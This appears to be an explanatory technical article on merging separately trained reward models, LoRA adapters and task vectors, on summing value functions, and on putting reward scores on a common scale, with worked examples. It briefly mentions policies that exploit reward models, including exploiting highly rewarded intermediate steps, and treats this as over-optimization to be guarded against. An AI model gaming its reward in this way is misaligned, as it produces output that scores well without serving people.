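# Combining separately trained reward models, adapters and task vectors without interference

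## Value components, ways of combining them, and what counts as interference

Developers of large language models often train parts of a model's character separately. One team produces a model that scores responses for helpfulness, another produces a set of weight changes that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and someone then has to combine the two in a single system. A *component* here means one of these separately trained pieces. Components that work well alone may work badly together, and research on combining them largely tries to explain when and why this happens and what to do about it.

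Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025), its paper on an enterprise model, that separate training let teams improve different capabilities at the same time, each with its own data and settings. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues reused fine-tuned models from a public repository in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) without needing the data used to train them. Developers can also adjust the balance between components after training. If a model is too cautious, they can reduce the weight of the safety component slightly without retraining.

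### Training the components

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on narrower material. If two developers fine-tune separate copies of the same starting model, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, they produce two *specialists*.

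Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting point the most important single factor in whether averaging models' weights works. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch may do similar things with quite differently arranged units. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model largely keep its original arrangement.

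Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers learn one from comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, reads a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one, y⁺, over the worse, y⁻. A *reward model* R is a network that learns from many such choices to give any response a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

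P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the loss −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)). If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A helpfulness score of 3 and a harmlessness score of 3 are therefore not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

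Helpfulness and harmlessness reward models can disagree about the same pair of responses. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model from the same pretrained network. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, which is already split into helpful and harmless parts. In one example, the harmlessness model treats a user's email request as a breach of privacy and prefers the refusal. The helpfulness model prefers the informative answer, and so does the mixed model, with a lower score.

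A reward model only judges. The model that writes the responses is the *policy*, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to write responses that score well. Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, a policy that chases the score without restraint ends up producing text that scores highly and reads badly. The standard remedy is a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model π₀, usually the model from which training began. The policy π maximises

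average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

An invented example illustrates the solution. A user asks a borderline question about household chemicals, and the policy has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. The example assumes that the two reward models already share a scale and that β is 1.

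| Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness policy | Harmlessness policy | Policy trained on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 0 | 57% | 8% | 27% |
| Careful partial answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 8% | 57% | 27% |

Unlike a reward model, a *value function* gives the total reward still to come from a given point, assuming a particular policy continues from there. It therefore changes when the policy changes, even if the reward stays the same.

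Fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network, or it can go through an *adapter*. The most common kind is LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation", which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (d by r) and A (r by k), with the rank r far smaller than d or k:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The constant α scales the update. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the stored checkpoint for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only some of the attention matrices. A developer can keep adapters as separate files and swap them, or multiply B by A and permanently add the result to the frozen weights.

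Multiplied out in this way, an adapter is a special case of a *task vector*. The term comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who defined it as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀

Adding τ back to θ₀ restores the specialist, and adding λτ with λ below 1 applies the change at reduced strength. The *norm* of τ, its length, measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The correct sum of two LoRA adapters is the sum of their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the factors before multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that neither training run produced.

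### Four places to combine them

The earliest stage at which a developer can combine helpfulness and harmlessness is in the reward scores. The developer adds the two rewards, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, and trains one policy on the sum. Turning several rewards into one number is called *scalarization*. For instance, the experiments in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) start with weights of one half each on a helpfulness reward model and a harmfulness "cost" model with its sign reversed. The last column of the table above shows the ideal outcome of this method. The drawback is that each new choice of w₁ and w₂ requires a new training run.

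The second place is the weights. *Merging* combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, usually without further training:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

If λ₁ and λ₂ sum to one, this is a weighted average of the two specialists. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one policy per reward from a shared starting point, averaged the weights in various proportions, and then chose the proportion using validation examples. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running either specialist. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of a helpful model and a harmless model is not guaranteed to behave like a compromise between them. For any one loss with curvature of at most L, the loss of an even average exceeds the average of the two specialists' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their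 weights. Doubling that distance therefore quadruples the bound.

One can also leave both models as they are and combine their output probabilities while they generate text. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each policy's probability to the power of its weight and multiply:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂

Multiplying the models' probabilities amounts to adding their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. With both weights at one half, the products for the table's example, rescaled to sum to one, are 27%, 45% and 27%, exactly the policy trained on the average score. They match because the solution is exponential in the reward, so multiplying exp(R₁/β) by exp(R₂/β) adds the rewards. A plain average of the probabilities gives a different policy, with 33%, 35% and 33%. The match holds for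 whole responses, when both policies started from the same reference, were trained with the same penalty and reached their optimum. Real policies do not quite reach it, and the practical version of the method works greedily, one token at a time. Every model must also run at once, but the models need only share a tokenizer, whereas merging requires the same architecture and the same starting point.

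The last option is to train a new model, a *student*, to imitate several specialists. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the responses itself and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on them. Lambert describes this as a popular though far from universal last step in recent training recipes, and reports nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agentic expert and an alignment expert, then distilling them into one model.

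### Trade-off and interference

A policy's scores on the chemicals question can be plotted with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical. Always answering in full gives the point (2, 0), always refusing gives (0, 2), and the careful partial answer gives (1.5, 1.5). A policy that mixes two responses falls on the straight line between their points. The outer edge, running from (2, 0) through (1.5, 1.5) to (0, 2), is the *Pareto front*, the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

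Now suppose that merging the two specialists produces a model that answers half of such questions in full and refuses the other half. It scores (1, 1), whereas each specialist scored 2 on its own objective. With equal weights on the objectives, the best available model lies on the front and scores 1.5 on both. The drop from 2 to 1.5 is a *trade-off*, which comes from a conflict between the objectives and which no method of combining can remove. The further drop from 1.5 to 1 puts the merged model inside the front. This is *interference*, a loss caused by how the components were combined, and a better method could in principle recover it.

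The front is hard to locate because it depends on which models one counts as attainable. The policy in the last column of the table scores only 1.23 on each objective, well short of 1.5, but interference isn't the cause. The KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model, and no policy that stays as close has a higher average score. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true front is unknown in real applications and has to be defined relative to a training procedure. They estimated it with policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards, with everything else held constant. This is a sensible estimate but not an exact one, since the merged models did marginally better than the retrained ones on Reddit summaries.

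Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These two figures alone don't show whether its failure to satisfy the other 18.5% of harmless requests is a necessary consequence of caution or an accident of distillation. To tell, we would also need the two experts' earlier scores and the other results that the same training could have produced.

### Three measures of interference

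Since the front is so hard to locate, studies measure interference in other ways, and their numbers do not convert into one another.

Some identify interference by one objective falling while another rises. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect" in conventional merging, where improving one domain may degrade another. But a model without interference shows the same effect when it moves along the front from (2, 0) towards (1.5, 1.5). Weighted averaging also makes some see-sawing likely, because the weights sum to one and raising one expert's weight lowers the rest. Cohere's *Command A* offers a more informative observation. The gain from raising an expert's weight was fairly intuitive, but the damage elsewhere was much less predictable. Cohere therefore also built merges that left out one expert at a time, to see which expert was hurting the others.

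A second approach compares the combined model with its parts. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) uses "normalized recovery", the share of the teachers' performance that a distilled student regains. Such a measure counts trade-off and interference together. For example, the ideal model at (1.5, 1.5) has zero interference, but it recovers 75% of each specialist's score and so appears to have lost a quarter of its ability.

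Tanwar and Atanasova use a related figure, *retention*, which is the share of test items the mixed model judged correctly among those that at least one single-objective reward model judged correctly. Across 54 small reward models, it averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. A reward model that chose between two responses at random would retain half of the items, so the baseline is 0.5 rather than zero. Some of the losses were still heavy. On one set of adversarial comparisons, designed to catch superficially helpful answers, the harmlessness models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%, so the mixed models evidently judged much as the helpfulness models did. The mixed models were trained on both datasets at once, not built by combining finished components. Retention here therefore measures a weakness of joint training, and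 it compares the mixed models with single-objective models rather than with a Pareto front.

The third measure, *non-additivity*, is the difference between the merged model's behavior and the result predicted by adding the separate effects. Suppose the starting model refuses 40% of harmful requests, the harmlessness task vector alone raises this by 30 points, and the helpfulness vector alone lowers it by 10. Adding these effects gives 60%, so if the merged model refuses 45%, the non-additivity is −15 points. The nearest theoretical idea is weight disentanglement, which means that each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify this property as the crucial factor in whether adding task vectors works. Non-additivity is the easiest of the three measures to compute because it requires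 neither a front nor a guess about the best possible model. However, it doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. A merged model that refuses 75% of the harmful requests is as far from additive as the one that refuses 45%, but most developers would welcome the higher refusal rate.

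## Checking whether the values can be added exactly

Rewards on the same scale can be added directly. If an action scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, it scores 4 in total, whatever happens next. Value functions are harder to add because they count future reward, which depends on later choices. A developer who wants to reuse what two trained agents have learned, without another training run, therefore needs to know whether adding their values is valid.

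The usual form of value function for this purpose is the action value Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of Q^π(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action π takes there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a fixed policy, the equation uses only sums and averages, so if r = r_A + r_B, the value for r is exactly the value for r_A plus the value for r_B.

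Optimal values are different. They assume the best available action at every later step, so a maximum over a′ takes the place of the average over the policy's actions, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima:

max [Q_A(s′, a′) + Q_B(s′, a′)] ≤ max Q_A(s′, a′) + max Q_B(s′, a′)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for both objectives. Otherwise the right-hand side adds the values of two futures that cannot both happen.

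### The junction

Suppose an agent can take a sure option that gives a reward of 6 on objective A and 6 on objective B, written (6, 6). Alternatively, it can walk to a junction, where it must choose between (10, 0) on the left and (0, 10) on the right. There is no discounting.

| First move | Value for A | Value for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Junction, with each value learned separately | 10 | 10 | 20 |
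| Junction, with both values learned under the policy actually followed (here, always left) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent trained only for A correctly learns that the junction is worth 10, since it would turn left. An agent trained only for B also learns a value of 10, since it would turn right. These values add to 20, so the combined agent chooses the junction over the sure 12, but no route through the junction yields more than 10. The combined agent loses 2 points that were available, so the loss is interference rather than a trade-off. A vote would do no better, since both agents prefer the junction to the sure option.

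Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied a design of this kind in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each of several subagents has its own reward function and learns its own action values. A central arbitrator adds up the values for each possible action and takes the action with the largest sum. They found that this leads to a globally optimal policy when the subagents learn with local Sarsa, but to suboptimal behaviour when they learn with local Q-learning. In Sarsa (named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action), a subagent updates its estimate using the next action that the whole agent takes, while in Q-learning it uses the next action that would be best for its own objective.

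The junction example shows why. Under Sarsa, if the arbitrator always breaks the tie by turning left, B's subagent soon learns a value of 0 for the junction. If the arbitrator turns left half the time, each subagent learns a value of 5. The sum is 10 either way, and the agent takes the sure option.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof for the general case. Let a* be the action with the highest summed value in the next state, and let every subagent j update towards r_j + γQ_j(s′, a*). Adding these targets gives r + γ · max Q_sum(s′, a′), which is the target a single agent would use if it learned the total reward directly. When the updates converge, the sum satisfies the equation for the global optimum, and that equation has only one solution. The proof requires every subagent to see the full state. A subagent with a partial view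 can't predict the arbitrator's next action, so convergence is no longer guaranteed, although Laroche and colleagues saw no failure to converge in their experiments.

Values learned under a joint policy can be added exactly, but they are hard to reuse because they are accurate only for that policy. If the developer adds a third objective or doubles the weight on B, the agent will make different choices and the old values will be out of date. The subagents therefore have to learn together, even though they are separate pieces of software.

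The modules' rewards also have to be on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf, both using Sarsa. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate a module that another programmer had written, the agent settled at a lower score. The values still added exactly, but the total was a poor measure of what the rabbit needed.

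### Agents that never choose

Summing separately optimized values can stop an agent from choosing any branch, which is worse than choosing the wrong one. Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if waiting there has a higher summed value than every action that makes progress. For example, if two goals have equal rewards and reaching either one ends the task, the agent stands still forever once the discount factor γ exceeds one half. This happens because waiting a turn appears to keep both rewards available at only a small discount. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the problem is the values themselves, not a tie between them.

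The same thing could happen in a conversation. In the earlier example of a borderline question about household chemicals, a full answer scores (2, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal (0, 2) and a careful partial answer (1.5, 1.5). Suppose the assistant can also ask a clarifying question, which scores (0, 0) and leads back to the same choice, with γ at 0.9. A value function learned for helpfulness alone values asking at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the best next step for helpfulness is a full answer. One learned for harmlessness alone also values it at 1.8, because the best next step is then a refusal. The sum of 3.6 is higher than the partial answer's 3, so the assistant keeps asking questions. Under the policy that is best for the two objectives combined, asking is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the assistant gives the partial answer at once.

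Attractors also occur in practice. Laroche and colleagues built a simplified Pac-Man game on an 11-by-11 grid, with fruit in about half of 75 places and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit adds 1 point and each touch from a ghost subtracts 10. They assigned one learner to each possible fruit location and added up the learners' values. With separately optimal values and γ at 0.9, the player walked to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, the same method played almost perfectly, because distant fruit no longer counted for much. But when they added noise to the rewards, learners with a low γ could not detect distant fruit. Values learned under the joint policy, with γ at 0.9, did better even with a hundred times the noise variance.

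They also tried values that assume all later moves are random. These add exactly, because the random policy is the same for every learner, and they produce no attractors. But they made the player too timid near ghosts, since they assume it might blunder into one, and it rarely collected all the fruit. Values that add exactly therefore don't guarantee good behaviour unless they also describe a policy worth following.

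A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any objective than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems, where work on one job doesn't undo work on another. Navigation doesn't meet this condition, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

### How far wrong the average can be

Where the components really were trained apart, the theory offers bounds. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, analysed agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions random. Up to a constant, this is a KL penalty towards a uniformly random policy, applied at every step. The penalty replaces the hard maximum with a softer one. The value of a state becomes

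V(s) = β · log [average over π₀ of exp(Q(s, a)/β)]

where π₀ is the reference policy and β the price of drifting from it, as before. For the averaged reward ½(r₁ + r₂), let Q̄ be the average of the two separately optimal action values and Q* the true optimum. Then

Q̄(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̄(s, a) − C(s, a)

The average is never too low, and it is too high by at most C. C is the sum of the disagreement between the two specialists' policies along the future path where they disagree most. Disagreement in each state is measured by the Rényi divergence of order one half, −2 log Σ √(π₁(a)π₂(a)), which is zero for identical policies and infinite for policies that share no action.

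In the junction example, the averaged reward is 6 for the sure option and 5 for either branch. With a uniform reference policy, the figures are as follows.

| β | Average of the separate values at the junction | Correct value | Combined agent goes to the junction | Optimal agent goes to the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.31 | 5 | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 6.20 | 5 | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 5.62 | 5 | 49.5% | 48.8% |

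At β = 1 the two specialists nearly always turn opposite ways. The bound allows an overestimate of 8.6, twice the actual 4.3. A heavier penalty makes their policies overlap and shrinks the error, which is why Haarnoja and colleagues expect more random policies to combine better. But the last two columns show that at β = 20 the combined agent is close to optimal mainly because the optimal agent itself chooses almost at random.

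Their experiments worked well, partly because both tasks in each pair could be done at once, unlike at the junction. In simulation, they trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position. Neither task constrained the other's coordinate. Across three targets, the combined policies left the cylinder an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units away, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined goals. They then combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks on a real robot arm with one for avoiding an obstacle. In ten trials each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, the stacking policy succeeded in three but hit the obstacle every time, and the combined policy succeeded in all ten without a collision.

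*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) tests averaging the values on both compatible and conflicting goals. Averaging transferred well when the goals were compatible, but when one goal was on the left and another on the right, the agent failed to commit to either direction. A third, "tricky" pair of tasks was compatible in most states and in sharp conflict in one corner. Learning the correction C and subtracting the overestimate led to optimal policies on every pair. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to any bounded function of the rewards. It shows that the correction is the optimal value function of another task, so ordinary algorithms can learn it, even from data left over from the earlier training. In the paper's small mazes,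 this took fewer iterations than learning the combined task from scratch. It still requires a training run, which a developer could use for other things.

The upper bound still holds without a KL penalty. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any positive weights the weighted sum of the optimal values is at least the optimal value of the weighted reward, even when actions have random outcomes. They also proved that if the combined reward is the larger of two rewards ("or"), its optimal value is at least the larger of their optimal values. If it is the smaller ("and"), its optimal value is at most the smaller of the two. This last bound is nearly useless at the junction. Both separate values are 10, so the bound is 10, but the true "and" value is 0 because each branch gives one objective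 no reward.

### Where composition is exact

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, proved an exact rule for a soft version of "or". Let w₁, …, wₙ be non-negative weights that sum to one. If the combined reward at the end of the task is

r = β · log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ/β)

then the optimal values combine by the same formula:

Q* = β · log Σ wₖ exp(Qₖ*/β)

As β approaches zero, the weights stop mattering and the formula becomes a plain maximum. At the junction, the maximum of the separate values is 10, and an agent that needs to satisfy only one objective can collect 10 there. The separate values are therefore exactly right for "or", even though adding them gave the wrong result.

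The theorem has strict conditions. The tasks may differ only in the reward they give at terminal states, where an episode ends, so every step along the way must pay the same in all of them. The outcome of each action must be certain. Total reward must also be undiscounted. These conditions matter because the proof works with Z = exp(Q/β), for which the equation of optimal value reads

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) · average over π₀ of Z(s′, a′)

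This equation is linear in Z, so when all the tasks share the factor in front, a weighted sum of their solutions also solves it. If the next state is random or γ is below one, the equation is no longer linear and the argument fails.

Even where the conditions hold, developers seldom want to combine values with "or". They want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, for example. Haarnoja and colleagues make the same point about robots, which usually have to meet all their objectives at once.

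Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, obtained exact rules for "and" and "not" as well as "or", so an agent can solve any logical combination of its base tasks with no further learning. Their method requires each component to have a goal-oriented value function, which keeps a separate value for every possible ending. An ordinary value function keeps only the value of the best reachable ending, which is why both values at the junction are 10. With separate values, "and" takes the smaller of 10 and 0 for each branch, so the junction's value is correctly 0. The method also restricts the dynamics and, as Adamczyk and colleagues point out, again lets the base tasks differ only at terminal states. It therefore suits an agent sent to fetch one object or another, but not a harmlessness reward that can apply at any step.

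*Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, allow rewards to differ everywhere, provided each reward is a weighted sum of the same features. For each stored policy, the agent learns how much of each feature that policy will accumulate. Given new weights, it can then compute the value of taking each action and following any stored policy afterwards, and choose the action with the highest value. At the junction, the features can be the rewards for A and B. Both specialists' policies earn a total of 10 there, so the agent correctly prefers the total of 12.

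The method guarantees a policy at least as good as the stored ones, but it can miss a compromise that none of them would choose. Suppose the junction has a third exit with rewards (8, 8). Neither specialist would take it, so successor features still give the junction a value of 10, and the agent takes the 12 instead. Summing the separate optima still gives the junction a value of 20, which is too high, but the agent goes there, finds that (8, 8) has the largest sum and collects 16. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* reports a similar pattern, in which choosing among stored policies did well on the incompatible pair but did not consistently exploit the compatible one.

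### Two things to check

Before adding two value functions, a developer should check that both were learned with the same states, actions, dynamics (the consequences of each action) and discount factor. Any KL penalty must also have the same strength and reference policy. If one agent learned its values in a test environment where it could undo any file deletion, those values will be too optimistic wherever deletion is permanent, and adding a second set of values can't correct them. Adamczyk and colleagues show that a change in dynamics requires its own learned correction.

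If the dynamics match, the remaining check is whether later choices made for one objective rule out good outcomes for the other. Without a KL penalty, the sum is exact when every later state has an action that is best for both A and B. A state meets this condition if all its actions are equally good for one of the objectives. The original chemicals question passes because the whole response is a single choice, with no later states. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities gave the right answer there for the same reason. There is more reason to doubt the sum in longer tasks, especially at steps the agent can't undo, such as sending a message or spending a budget.

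There is a numerical version of this check, and it needs no retraining. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, start from any estimate Q of the combined task's values, which may be a sum of components, and compute how far it is from agreeing with itself one step later:

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) − Q(s, a)

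V(s′) is the value of the next state according to the same estimate. The true optimal value lies between r + γ(average of V(s′) + min Δ/(1 − γ)) and the same expression with max Δ. If Δ is zero everywhere, the sum is exactly right. For the move to the junction, the summed estimate is 20, the immediate reward is 0 and the best summed value on arrival is 10, so Δ is −10, which shows the double counting. But the minimum and maximum range over all states and actions. In a large task the developer can compute them only for a sample, and a sample that contains no junctions will make the sum look exact.

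## Putting separate reward models on one scale

Rewards can be added correctly only if they share a scale, and separately trained reward models almost never do. To combine a response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, a developer must decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Preference training doesn't determine this ratio, because each model learns only from comparisons on its own objective.

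### What preference training fixes

Adding a fixed number to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. So does adding any amount C(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, since the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + C(x)

A single score from a reward model has no meaning by itself, because two models with identical preferences can score the same answers very differently. One might score every answer to a cooking question around 8 and every answer to a question about medication around −3, while the other might do the reverse.

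Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the trained policy if the developer sums the rewards and trains with a KL penalty. The constant multiplies the probability of each response by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constant does matter when the developer compares scores across prompts, applies a threshold or takes the minimum of two scores.

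The difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance, 2 points to 88% and 4.6 points to 99%. The gap therefore measures how much annotators agree, not how important the preference is. Nearly everyone prefers a recipe without spelling mistakes to the same recipe with them, so that gap might be 4 or 5 points. If only 70% of annotators prefer a medical answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to one that doesn't, because the rest miss the omission, the gap is 0.85.

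Careless labelling also shrinks the gaps. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% among the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. If all comparisons were equally hard, each labeller would have sided with the majority 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 points. Clearer instructions would widen the gap without making the objective more important.

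A reward model's scale also depends on its training. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed reward models gave scores closer to zero than the single-objective models did, even on pairs that the mixed models judged correctly. The usual accuracy test can't detect this, since multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the rankings. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOmnia, a method that compares a reward model with reference judgments on groups of responses and checks the sign and relative size of the resulting training signal as well as the ranking.

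Reward models can be trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained models to predict ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Ratings fix both the zero point and the unit of each attribute's scale. But a one-point gain in helpfulness may not be worth the same as a one-point gain in coherence, so someone still has to choose the weights.

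### Standardizing the scores

Suppose response A scores 3.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, while response B scores 1.0 and 0.9. Across a sample of responses, the standard deviation is 4 for helpfulness scores and 0.2 for harmlessness scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by the spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 |
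| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.25 + 4.50 = 4.75 |

A has the higher plain sum, by 1.3 points, because annotators would prefer its helpfulness 88% of the time and B's harmlessness only 67% of the time. B has the higher standardized sum, by 3, because its lead in harmlessness is three and a half standard deviations, while A's lead in helpfulness is half a standard deviation.

Standardizing here gives harmlessness 20 times as much weight, relative to helpfulness, as the plain sum does, so it is not a neutral step. A scores higher if a point of harmlessness counts for less than 2.9 points of helpfulness, and B scores higher if it counts for more. It would be more honest to choose this weight directly, by looking at pairs like A and B and deciding which response the assistant should give.

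The result also depends on which prompts are in the sample. A spread as small as 0.2 would be expected from ordinary prompts, where nearly every response is harmless, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences between safe answers. If the developer adds hostile prompts and the spread rises to 2, A's standardized total becomes 0.85 and B's 0.70, so A wins again even though the original scores are the same.

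The spread should be measured across several responses to each prompt. If it is measured across single responses to many prompts, it includes variation in the arbitrary per-prompt constants C(x), and a reward model whose constants happen to vary widely will lose influence for no good reason. Standardizing within each prompt, by subtracting its mean score and dividing by its own spread, removes the constants altogether. But on a prompt where every response is equally harmless, it makes noise as large as a real difference in harmlessness.

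### Excellent on one value, bad on another

Whether or not the rewards are standardized, a weighted sum lets a high enough score on one objective offset any low score on the other. A developer who wants responses to be acceptable on both objectives needs a rule that stops rewarding improvement on either one beyond some point.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a rule from probabilities. They call a response "good" on an objective if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score R_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(R − R_ref). The aim is a policy that samples from the reference model's responses in proportion to their chance of being good. Because the best policy under a KL penalty is exponential in the score, the right score u is the logarithm of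 that chance:

u = log σ(R − R_ref)

For two objectives, the chance that a response is good on both is the product of the separate chances, provided the two judgments of a given response are independent. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

u = log σ(R₁ − R₁,ref) + log σ(R₂ − R₂,ref)

Adding the transformed scores therefore works as a logical "and". When a response is far below the reference, its transformed score falls almost point for point with the original, but when it is far above, further gains barely raise the transformed score. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's starting probability by ten times as much as the first's. The transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01 times as much.

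The next table compares the sum, the transformed sum and the minimum. Its first two rows use an example from Wang and colleagues, in which one response is good with probability 0.9 on both objectives, and a second is good with probability 0.45 on one objective and 0.99 on the other. The third row is an invented, more extreme case.

| Response (scores above the references) | Sum | Sum of log-sigmoids | Minimum |
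|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both (2.2, 2.2) | 4.4 | −0.21 | 2.2 |
| Weak on one, excellent on the other (−0.2, 4.6) | 4.4 | −0.81 | −0.2 |
| Bad on one, superb on the other (−3, 9) | 6.0 | −3.05 | −3.0 |

The plain sum ties the first two and ranks the worst response highest. Both other rules put the balanced response first.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an annotator who distrusts a response may mark it down on everything. The assumption does not affect the ranking in this example, because the chance of being good on both lies between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one, whatever the dependence. It matters more when the products are close.

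With the transformed sum, a low score on one objective doesn't necessarily rule a response out. The sum prefers a response at (−3, 5) to one at (−2, −2) because it adds up the shortfalls, whereas the minimum prefers the second. The minimum has the opposite weakness, since it ignores every score except the worst. It treats (−1, −1) and (−1, 3) as equal, so it gives no credit for improving one objective while the other is the bottleneck.

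The minimum is also the most sensitive to scale. Of the original responses A and B, B has the higher minimum raw score, 0.9 to 0.2. Dividing by the spreads of 4 and 0.2 gives A the higher minimum, 0.75 to 0.25, so standardizing reverses the choice, as it did for the sum, but in the opposite direction. Subtracting 1 from every raw helpfulness score also gives A the higher minimum, even though this shift doesn't change the preference-training loss. Anyone who uses a minimum has to fix both the zero and the unit of each score first.

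Taking the minimum has been more popular for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues report that training a policy on the lowest prediction from an ensemble of reward models for a single objective reduces over-optimization by guarding against one model's error. They also describe PURE, a method that uses rewards for each step of a solution. Summing those rewards encouraged models to exploit highly rewarded intermediate steps, and a rule based on the minimum reduced this.

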